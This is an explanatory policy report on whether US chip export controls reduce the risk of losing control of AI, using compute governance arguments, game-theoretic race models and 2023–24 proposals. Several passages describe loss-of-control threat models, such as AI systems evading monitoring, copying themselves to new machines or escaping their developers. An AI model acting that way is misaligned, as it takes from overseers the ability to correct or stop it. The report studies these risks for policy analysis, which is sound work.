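# Semiconductor export controls as a way to reduce the risk of losing control of AI

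## What chip controls are and how they are supposed to prevent loss of control

Semiconductor export controls forbid the sale of certain chips abroad or require a government licence for it. The US rules that most affect artificial intelligence cover advanced AI chips, which are processors built to train or run large AI models (such as Nvidia's H100), and the machines that make these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, which mainly target China.

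BIS sets technical limits on chips, and a company needs a licence to sell a Chinese buyer any chip that exceeds them. BIS presumes that it will refuse applications for the strongest chips, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. Since January 2026, it has judged applications for the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip, case by case. The rules also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of American content. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) traces this system to a 2018 statute in which Congress sought to restrict exports that could "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country".

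Since 2023, some AI lab leaders, policy analysts and safety researchers have offered a different reason for the controls. They argue that humanity is less likely to lose control of AI if Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips.

### Why frontier models take so many chips

Building a large AI model is mostly arithmetic. In pre-training, the first and most computationally intensive stage, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, when its predictions are poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute is the computing power available to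 train and run models. A frontier developer is an organisation able to train models at or near the best capability of the day.

Developers buy so much compute because larger training runs have kept producing better models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. American officials were acting on this pattern when they turned the chip controls towards AI in 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) in 2023, and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could take millions by 2030.

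National chip totals can mislead, because a country needs only one laboratory that can use enough chips at once to have a frontier developer. CSIS estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI processors and China 4.6 million, yet judged that China could still gather 100,000 in one place, enough to match the largest American training runs at the time of writing.

Developers behind the frontier can also use less compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Distillation can help a developer get closer to the frontier, but it cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy from. New ways of spreading one training job over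 several data centres have also made large single clusters less necessary.

### Why chips are easier to restrict than ideas

The standard account of why governments can control AI through hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and talent) on four properties:

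- Detectability: frontier training needs thousands of chips in large buildings with heavy power and cooling, and these are hard to hide, though not impossible.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it.
- Quantifiability: an inspector can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
- Concentration of supply: a handful of companies dominate several steps of production.

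Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four and rate data, algorithms and talent high on none. The contrast is clearest with algorithms. Anyone can copy a published method at almost no cost, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. But a chip running one developer's calculation is unavailable to every other developer.

A few governments acting together can deny a country both advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, mainly because so few companies and countries produce either. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuits. Each machine costs over $100 million, and the technology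 took decades to develop. According to AI Frontiers, only the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make advanced chipmaking tools. The Netherlands and Japan adopted controls similar to the American ones.

Memory is another bottleneck. AI processors need stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the three suppliers. Four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of this memory in the second half of 2025, after new US controls had effectively closed the Chinese market. When a component is sold out, the units that Chinese firms cannot buy go into American companies' chips, so the controls may shift compute between countries without reducing the world's total. American developers could then reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

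Hardware controls also lose most of their effect once a model exists. A trained model is a file, and Sastry and colleagues point out that running a single copy takes relatively little compute. A thief can steal the file, or the developer can publish the parameters for anyone to run or alter, which makes it an open-weight model. Developers can also use chips without owning them. Chinese companies could rent controlled chips in foreign data centres, known as remote access, until BIS moved to restrict the practice in November 2026, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

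### Loss of control, misuse and military advantage

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Sources differ on the exact definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts cases where there is no clear path to regaining control, including those in which people passively hand over more and more decisions. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* distinguishes three grades (deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control), because some existing definitions include failures that already happen and others cover only scenarios with far more advanced systems. The argument for chip controls concerns severe cases, in which one developer's mistake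 could harm everyone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that must all be met for loss of control to occur. A system must be capable of undermining human control, for instance by evading monitoring or copying itself to new machines. It must have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, which can arise when training gives it goals that its developers did not intend. And people must deploy it where it has the access and permissions to do damage. Chip controls directly affect capability, since they influence who can build very capable systems and when. They change propensity and deployment only if they lead developers or governments to behave differently.

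Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The Singapore Consensus, from August 2026, reports evidence that current systems use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about components of the danger, not as proof that today's systems could cause full loss of control.

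Misuse is a separate danger from loss of control, in which the system does what a user who intends harm wants. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defends export controls largely as a way to limit what such rogue actors can do. The two dangers can overlap, since a person could instruct a system to escape oversight.

Military advantage is another separate goal. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a policy directed against "military-civil fusion", China's effort to turn commercial advances in chips and AI to military use. CSIS writes about who will reach artificial general intelligence first and gain lasting dominance from it. On these grounds, the controls should prevent China from building a powerful model that obeys its makers perfectly. Someone worried only about loss of control would have little objection to that model, but would be alarmed by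 an American model that its makers could not stop, however long the American lead. Evidence that the controls weaken China's military or chip industry therefore does not show that they reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

### The argument in five claims

Written out in full, the argument from chip controls to a lower risk of losing control needs all of the following:

1. Frontier AI needs large amounts of compute.
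2. Export controls keep that compute from Chinese developers.
3. As a result there are fewer frontier developers, or the American lead is longer. (A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next in capability, usually given in months.)
4. Fewer frontier developers, or a longer American lead, lower the risk of losing control of AI.
5. The side effects of the controls do not cancel the gain.

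The evidence supports fairly well the claim that frontier training needs compute, with distillation as the main qualification. It is less clear whether the controls withhold enough compute. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reported that most assessments found chip smuggling relatively small. The same month, AI Frontiers described the volume as significant and added that a shell company working with Huawei had illegally obtained over two million chips from TSMC. It also found that the controls had badly slowed Chinese chipmaking while Chinese models stayed competitive with American ones, which complicates the inference that fewer chips mean fewer frontier developers.

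Someone who supports the controls for military reasons can accept the first three claims without the fourth. The argument is about loss of control because of the fourth claim, which can be true in four ways.

Chip controls could reduce the risk of an accident by limiting how many organisations can build a sufficiently powerful system, since each one that does might make the fatal mistake. Suppose that eight developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The probability that all eight avoid one is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so the total risk is about 34%. If controls keep three of the eight from building such a system, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The 5% figure is invented for illustration.

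In this example, two-thirds of the risk remains, and even a single developer would pose a 5% risk. Chip controls on China also don't reduce the number of American developers, and if they only delay a Chinese developer, they postpone its chance of an accident without removing it.

It is also doubtful that the developers' risks are independent. Frontier developers mostly use the same basic design, the transformer, and learn from each other's published work and sometimes from each other's models. If one developer's safety methods have a hidden flaw, the others' may share it. In the extreme case where all developers fail or succeed together, the total risk is 5% whether there are eight of them or five. More realistically, suppose there is a 3% chance of a shared flaw that causes disaster whoever is building, and the rest of each developer's 5% risk is independent. The total risk is then about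 18% with eight developers and 13% with five, so removing three lowers it by five percentage points instead of eleven. A near miss at one developer could also make the others safer by frightening them into taking more care.

**Less race pressure.** Race pressure is the incentive to cut safety work because a rival is ahead or close behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that those who deploy AI may invest less in safeguards when these are expensive or slow to develop. The argument is that an American developer could spend a few more weeks on testing if Chinese rivals lacked the chips to catch up. If greater care cut each developer's risk from 5% to 3% in the example above, the total risk from all eight would fall to about 22%, slightly lower than if three of them were removed. But an American developer's nearest rival may well be another American developer with the same access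 to chips, and a rival that has fallen far behind might take larger risks to catch up. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study which effect is stronger.

A country or company that is a year ahead could stop for six months to study the safety of its systems and still be in front. But it would have to choose to stop, and export rules don't require it to. It would also have to use the time productively. Giving AI systems the goals their developers intend is still an unsolved scientific problem, and six months may or may not be enough to make progress on it. The lead must also belong to the developer that would do this work. An American lead over China doesn't give spare time to an American laboratory that fears being overtaken by another one nearby.

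**One legal system.** If every frontier developer fell under American law, Congress could require tests, inspections or even a halt without first negotiating a treaty with China. This is the most demanding of the four, because it fails if even one capable developer is outside the system, or if a sufficiently powerful model is stolen or published. Delaying China by a few months helps only during those months. The US government would also have to choose to regulate. Sastry and colleagues add that restricting compute can concentrate power in the countries and companies that keep access to it.

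These routes depend on the controls having different effects. If Chinese developers keep working but fall some months behind, there may be more time for safety, but the number of possible accidents and the number of legal systems stay the same.

Critics focus on the controls' side effects. Restricting chip exports gives Chinese companies a reason to make their own, and CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic products would reach half of China's AI chip market in 2026. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings commentary which argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with less compute. Defenders reply that China was seeking independence in chips long before 2022, so the controls cannot be the only cause of that effort.

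The political side effect bears most directly on loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story of an AI race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. If Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China down, they could strengthen that story and make it harder to agree on safety measures that neither country can secure alone. In the worked example, a fairly small increase in the risk from each developer would undo the benefit of having fewer of them. Five developers who each have a 7.9% chance of causing a disaster produce the same total risk, 34%, as eight at 5%.

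## What a model of an AI race says about leads and the number of developers

Chip controls could make each developer more or less careful, depending on how developers respond to their rivals. Researchers analyze these responses with game theory, the study of what each player would choose given the others' choices. Many later papers build on the model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016.

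"Racing to the Precipice" was written nine years before the United States aimed its chip export controls at AI, and its model doesn't include chips or countries. The paper is concerned with an extremely powerful AI whose developers skimped on the precautions needed to keep it under control, so the model is about loss of control rather than military balance.

### How the race works

Several teams compete to build the first such AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

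A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity can represent hostility between governments.

If every team chose complete safety, the most capable team would win and there would be no disaster. But a team slightly behind could then win by giving up a little safety, and the leader would have to give up some too. Armstrong and colleagues look for the race's Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

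### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the gap between the leader and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can stand aside, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Or it can try to win, but to close the gap it must set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ. It will undercut the leader when

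*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1, without losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues state this result, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive the same formula as a limiting case of a more general model.

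With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses *s* = 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. The runner-up gains nothing by cutting corners to win, since winning that way and standing aside are both worth 0.3 to it. If the leader chose *s* = 0.8 instead, the runner-up would cut corners, because doing so would be worth almost 0.5 to it and standing aside would be worth 0.4.

Now suppose chip controls lengthen the lead to 0.45. The table shows what happens at different levels of enmity (all the values are invented).

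| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (Δ/*e*) | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |

If the controls don't change enmity, the risk falls from 40% to 10%. If they also raise enmity to 0.9, the risk rises to 50%, which is higher than without controls. The break-even point is an enmity of 0.75, because the risk depends only on the ratio of enmity to the lead. The controls reduce the risk if they lengthen the lead by a larger percentage than they raise enmity. Evidence that they have lengthened the American lead therefore isn't enough to show whether they have made a disaster less likely.

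Enmity might be high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, because the players are already rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would badly damage the loser's security. Export controls could plausibly affect both. The Chinese government may see them as a hostile act, and it may also conclude that a country willing to withhold chips would use a victory in AI against China. Finding out how far hostility between the governments has actually risen requires evidence from outside the model.

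The formula also measures the lead in units of precaution rather than months. A lead of 0.3 means that the leader can take 0.3 more precaution than the runner-up and still tie. There is no agreed way to convert calendar time into this unit, so the two-year lead discussed by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, can't be entered directly into the formula.

### The number of teams and what they know

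When capabilities are public, extra teams add danger because they tend to narrow the gap between the best and second-best team. Armstrong and colleagues treat capabilities as random draws between 0 and a number µ. With *n* teams, the average gap is then µ/(*n* + 1), which is a sixth of the range with five teams and a ninth with eight. Extra developers matter here only because they push the winner to hurry, which is a different argument from saying that each one is another chance of an accident.

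But chip controls don't remove developers at random. If they remove only developers in third place or lower, the gap between the top two stays the same, and so does the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Each team then chooses a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), up to 1, where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. A high µ means skill matters more than risk-taking. With µ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, eight teams produce a 50% risk and five teams produce a 20% risk. But if enmity rose to 0.8 as the number of teams fell to five, the risk would still be 50%. Greater enmity could therefore cancel the benefit of having fewer developers, just as it could cancel the benefit of a longer lead.

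However, if each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer when µ is high enough. Weak teams take the most risk in this case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one. This exception probably matters little where the danger is greatest. At an enmity of 0.5, the formula for this case gives five teams a lower risk than two only when the total risk is about 5% or lower.

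More surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. The race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability. At maximum enmity, it is also safer for teams to know only their own capability than to know everyone's, because two teams that can see they are close will both take fewer safety precautions. At low enmity and low µ, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

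Emery-Xu and colleagues qualify this finding by adding luck, so that a team can win without the highest score, which was impossible in the 2013 model. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory much more likely. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, because it lets a team that is hopelessly behind see that cutting corners won't help. The disaster they study is any accident with a powerful military technology that harms all states, and their examples include misaligned AI.

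Their historical cases suggest that a false belief about a lead can matter as much as the lead itself. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the United States was far behind. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The missile race was a military danger, not a loss of control, but American officials who overestimate Chinese AI could make the same mistake.

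Companies can also hide their progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) covers the case where firms agree to slow down but can see each other's internal capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the losers of the race can cause a disaster too. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state benefits less from its own caution. This version seems to fit loss of control better, since a runner-up's system could also escape its makers' control.

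### Laggards who gamble

In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a longer lead never increases the risk unless enmity rises too. This does not hold in some later models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe examine when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. They name accidental escalation and uncontrolled proliferation as the shared dangers, so their result applies to loss of control only by analogy.

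In the model, a laggard is cautious if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. But if the rivals are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly close to the leader in capability, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

This is a problem for chip controls that work only partly. Controls might persuade China to stop competing if they left it no realistic chance of catching up, but if they left it some way behind, still capable and angrier than before, they could give it reason to gamble.

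There is some behavioural evidence for the same tendency. In a 2026 study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The game is very different from a government's decision about superintelligence, but the result makes it less likely that the laggard's risk-taking in the model is only an artefact of the mathematics.

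The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to loss of control. In its model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing causes none. Each state's choice depends on the size of the lead, the advantage of winning, how uncertain the race is, and how bad an uncontrolled system would be compared with the benefit of a safe victory.

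In the model, a lead can make a mutual pause unstable. One example assumes that loss of control is twice as bad as winning is good, that the winner takes everything, and that there is little uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale). If neither state leads, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. If one state has a lead of 0.2, it prefers to pause whatever its rival does. But the rival has only a 12% chance of winning if both pause, so it races, which raises its chance to about 38% and results in a 5.7% total risk of catastrophe.

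This lead reduces the risk if the alternative was an all-out race at parity, which carries a 15% risk, but increases it if the alternative was a mutual pause, which carries none. A lead of 0.5 brings the risk below half a percent because the laggard, though still racing, would almost never win.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that states have more reason to pause as they come to see loss of control as worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a model in which the winner takes almost everything. In this model, as the risk of catastrophe grows, competitors rush to deploy under a wider range of conditions, even when they expect to be worse off for it. If that is right, fear of catastrophe can't be relied on to make a competitor that is behind stop.

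A leader could also use its advantage to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. A government that only withholds chips gets no such promise. Both sides sometimes have reason to keep the pact without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being first are high, this holds only for some sizes of the gap between them.

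### What happens when compute costs more

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closest to modelling export controls. Unlike the models discussed above, it includes compute as something developers buy, which they then divide between performance and safety. The danger it addresses is AI whose goals don't match human values.

If compute becomes more expensive for everyone, developers buy less of it for both safety and performance. The effect on the risk of disaster depends on how quickly compute improves safety (α), how quickly it improves performance (β), and how much harder each gain in performance makes safety (θ). If the developers are identical, a higher price increases safety only when θ is greater than α/β.

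For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its compute but divides it in the same proportions. If θ is 1.5, the odds that it avoids a disaster fall by about 16%, so expensive compute is good for safety. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 19%, so expensive compute is harmful. Researchers don't know which case describes the most advanced systems.

Export controls raise the cost of compute for one side only. Jensen and colleagues study the opposite case, a discount for one player. A large enough discount makes the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured player can spend freely on safety. But a small discount can increase the risk, unless improving performance makes safety only slightly harder to achieve.

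The model shows a similar pattern when one player worries more about safety than the other. Helping a player who is much more worried typically reduces the risk if only the winner can cause a disaster, but helping one who is only somewhat more worried often increases it. So it isn't enough for supporters of the controls to show that American developers are a little more careful than Chinese ones.

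The comparison with chip controls is rough, because a discount increases the total compute that players can afford, while a restriction reduces it. The players in the model also can't leave the race, although a Chinese developer giving up is one of the main ways strict controls might help. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically at many points but didn't prove them in general.

### Rivals at home and safety research that spreads

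Most of these models leave out the possibility of several rivals within one country, which matters a great deal for chip controls. Roussel and colleagues list such rivalries among the things their model omits. The 2013 model has many teams, but it gives every pair the same level of enmity.

The formula extends to rivals with different enmities. The leader must deter all of them, so its *s* can be no higher than the lowest Δ/*e* among them. Suppose the Chinese rival is again 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.5, which limits the leader to *s* = 0.6. An American rival is 0.14 behind with an enmity of 0.2, which limits the leader to 0.7. If controls increase the Chinese gap to 0.45, the limit set by the Chinese rival rises to 0.9, but the American rival still limits the leader to 0.7. The risk falls from 40% to 30%, not to 10%. If Chinese enmity also rises to 0.9, the risk still goes up to 50%.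 In this example, the American rival reduces the benefit of the controls but not their possible harm.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) suggests that this domestic pressure could be large. In its model, each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. The laboratory gets the full benefit of arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates, including loss of control. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the risk would be 4.1%.

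These figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and several assumed values, so they are not forecasts. The comparison between policies is more useful. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gains much less safety than it would from a rule that binds everyone. But Gan's model doesn't include export controls, so it can't show how much a Chinese rival that is further behind adds to the pressure to race.

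The models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Jensen and Roussel and their colleagues also leave out a benefit of a longer lead. They assume that a developer's precautions protect only its own system, but a leader that found a better way to control AI could publish it, and its rivals could use it. A lead spent on such research would then be worth more than Δ/*e* implies, because it would make the laggard's system safer too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also covers risk compensation, in which developers respond to a safer technology by using more dangerous versions of it, and this might cancel part of the gain.

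In the model, the race also usually ends when one developer wins. Roussel and colleagues point out that the loser might continue and build its own superintelligence, which could also escape control. The calculation therefore leaves out the later risk from a Chinese developer that chip controls had only delayed.

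## First versions of the argument in 2023 and 2024

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, mainly on military grounds. Over the next two years, several people in and around the AI industry argued for controlling chips because AI itself might be dangerous, though they had different aims. Most of their plans could have slowed American developers, but one would have sped them up.

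### Chips sold on conditions

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was running the start-up Inflection AI when he published *The Coming Wave* in September 2023. The book is about containment, by which he means keeping people in control of powerful technologies as they spread. He treats chips as a choke point that could give governments time to build other safeguards. In an interview with Axios (*AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023), he called the spread of AI and synthetic biology inevitable, but said that people could still control AI because it depends on physical things such as chips and cables.

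Suleyman made a more specific proposal to the Financial Times, which Reuters summarised in *Google DeepMind co-founder calls for US to enforce AI standards* (2023). The United States would let Nvidia sell AI chips only to buyers who agreed to use them ethically. Buyers would have to accept at least the voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and other companies had made to the White House that July, and he thought the government should probably ask for more.

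He worried about several dangers, including loss of control and surveillance by autocratic governments. His proposal relied on both buying time and putting every developer under the same rules. American standards would apply to foreign companies through their chip orders, even if no treaty bound their governments.

This policy differs from denying chips to China because the condition applied to any buyer. A Chinese company that accepted it could in principle have bought whatever BIS still allowed. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a rule like this would make every team take more precautions without increasing any team's lead. If the rule held, a team that was behind couldn't win by taking fewer precautions than the others.

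The commitments were poorly suited to that purpose, though. Reuters gave the example of watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-generated content but does not stop a system from evading its developers. A seller also loses most of its leverage once it has delivered the chips. Nvidia could refuse the next order, but a buyer that already had enough chips could break its promise, and the breach might go unnoticed.

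### Breathing room for regulation at home

Five weeks earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should secure the AI supply chain, require safety tests for new models and fund research into better tests. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) described the chain as running from chipmaking machines through chips to companies' trained models, which thieves could "export" by copying them from the companies' servers.

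Amodei wanted the senators to concentrate on misuse, above all the possibility that within two or three years AI would help people make biological weapons. He considered loss of control a long-term risk that was "at least potentially real", and suggested that policymakers prepare for it by practising on nearer dangers. He wanted to secure the supply chain so that the United States would keep its lead and "bad actors" would not get the technology, though he didn't mention China by name.

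At the end of the testimony, Amodei connected supply-chain policies to loss of control. He wrote that the policies would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without giving up its lead. The standards could include tests of whether a system can escape control. He warned that they might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

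The argument therefore requires both a lead and domestic law. The lead gives Congress room to slow American companies down, but Congress must still pass the standards. In later essays, Amodei returned to the question of how to use a lead.

His testimony also contains figures that show why chips seemed a promising place to intervene. He measured the power of an AI system roughly as the number of chips used to train it, times their speed, times the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates would multiply a system's power by about 6 to 20 each year. A developer that could neither add chips nor replace them with faster ones would still double the power of its systems each year through better algorithms. After two years, its systems would be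 4 times as powerful by this measure as at the start, while an unrestricted rival's would be 32 to 400 times as powerful.

That is an upper limit on what controls could do, because it assumes that they cut a developer off completely. The totals also measure what goes into a model rather than how capable it is. Amodei said a bad actor could obtain powerful AI by building it, stealing it, or adapting an open-weight model, and chip controls mainly obstruct building it.

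### Controls first, a licensing agency later

In November 2022, the US State Department commissioned a study from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI. TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* reported in March 2024 that the contract was worth $250,000. The resulting plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), gives loss of control as much prominence as weaponisation and argues that the spread of advanced AI makes both more dangerous. It uses "loss of control" to mean that a system becomes so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact.

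Export controls belong to the first stage of the plan. The government would restrict the supply chain for advanced AI and impose interim safeguards on developers, then use the time gained to build basic oversight. Congress would later create an agency to license frontier AI. In the last stage, the United States would seek international law on AI safety and set up a supply-chain control regime with its allies.

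Harris and colleagues measure protection by "breakout" time, which is how long an actor would need to train a model from scratch that matches the best model at the time. For example, they describe rules that would keep everyone at least 18 months away from a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. Breakout time resembles a lead, but it assumes training from scratch, so a rival with stolen parameters would need far less time.

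According to TIME, the full plan says regulating the spread of AI hardware may be the "most important requirement to safeguard long-term global safety and security from ...". It suggests that the government explore granting export licences only for chips that can reveal whether someone is using them in a large training run. This would address the weakness in Suleyman's proposal, because the seller could check how buyers used the chips.

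The monitoring would help enforce a limit that also applied to American developers. Harris and colleagues wanted Congress to outlaw training runs above a certain amount of compute, and gave roughly the amount used for GPT-4 as an example. They expected the ban to "moderate race dynamics between all AI developers". Export controls alone can't do this, because much of the race they worried about was between American companies. Their plan is the only one of the four proposals that uses every way chip controls could improve safety. It would limit the number of developers, gain time, reduce race pressure and eventually put developers under common rules.

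In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz liked the structure of the plan but thought its limits were far too strict. Nobody would be allowed to train models in the highest tier, which began at 10²⁵ operations. He cited an estimate that training GPT-4, which was already on the market, had taken 2.1 × 10²⁵. A reply on behalf of the plan's authors said that the numbers were only illustrations.

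The plan's recommendations went further than its evidence. Harris and colleagues spent thirteen months on it and spoke to more than 200 people, including staff at frontier developers. But Mowshowitz pointed out that the most alarming testimony about missing safeguards came from three people, who might have been the three most worried of the 200. He wanted to know what share of interviewees thought their laboratory was unprepared. The plan acknowledges that the degree of risk from loss of control is uncertain, and it relies on theoretical arguments because direct evidence is lacking either way. Mowshowitz already agreed with the plan about the danger but didn't expect it to persuade an informed sceptic.

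Harris and colleagues also conceded that chip controls might not last. Too much regulation could strengthen foreign chip industries, and better algorithms could eventually make it impractical to contain AI by restricting compute. They suggested that the new agency might block the publication of research on efficiency, but admitted that this might not work. A reader of Mowshowitz's review pointed out that a legal limit on compute also gives researchers a strong reason to develop more efficient algorithms.

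Mowshowitz asked why China would sign a treaty that left the United States and its allies in charge of the chip supply. He was also less worried about foreign developers than about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at least for the next few years. He thought China got almost all its AI abilities from the United States by spying, training on American models and using open-weight ones. If he was right, restricting chips would leave the main source of danger in place and would not address several of the ways it spread.

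The government's funding of the plan doesn't show that it accepted loss of control as a reason for export controls. The plan's first page states that its views are not those of the State Department or the government, and the department didn't answer TIME's requests for comment. Officials in the department's nonproliferation bureau had wanted a study to help them decide whether to add AI to the risks they monitor. Greg Allen of CSIS told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban on large training runs.

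### A lead of years or a lead of months

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that tied safety much more closely to beating China. Aschenbrenner (2024) described reliable control of AI systems much smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable problem, and feared that things could go badly wrong if AI began to improve very rapidly. He also expected superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage.

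His argument about leads connects the two concerns. If the United States were years ahead of China, it could give up some of that time to make its systems safe, but with a lead of only months it would have no time to spare and would have to keep going. Of the four routes, this is the one in which a developer uses its lead to work on safety.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety rises steadily with its lead. Aschenbrenner's contrast between years and months suggests something closer to a threshold. If making a system safe took six months, controls that lengthened the American lead from two months to five would add no safety, but controls that lengthened it to six or seven would allow enough time for the work. Whether a given set of controls is worthwhile would therefore depend on how long the safety work takes, which nobody knows.

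He also treated chip controls as secondary to other ways of getting a lead. He thought China could compete on both compute and algorithms, so he put more weight on stopping espionage at American laboratories, building the largest data centres in the United States and organising a government-led project. He expected much of the lead to come from the United States moving faster.

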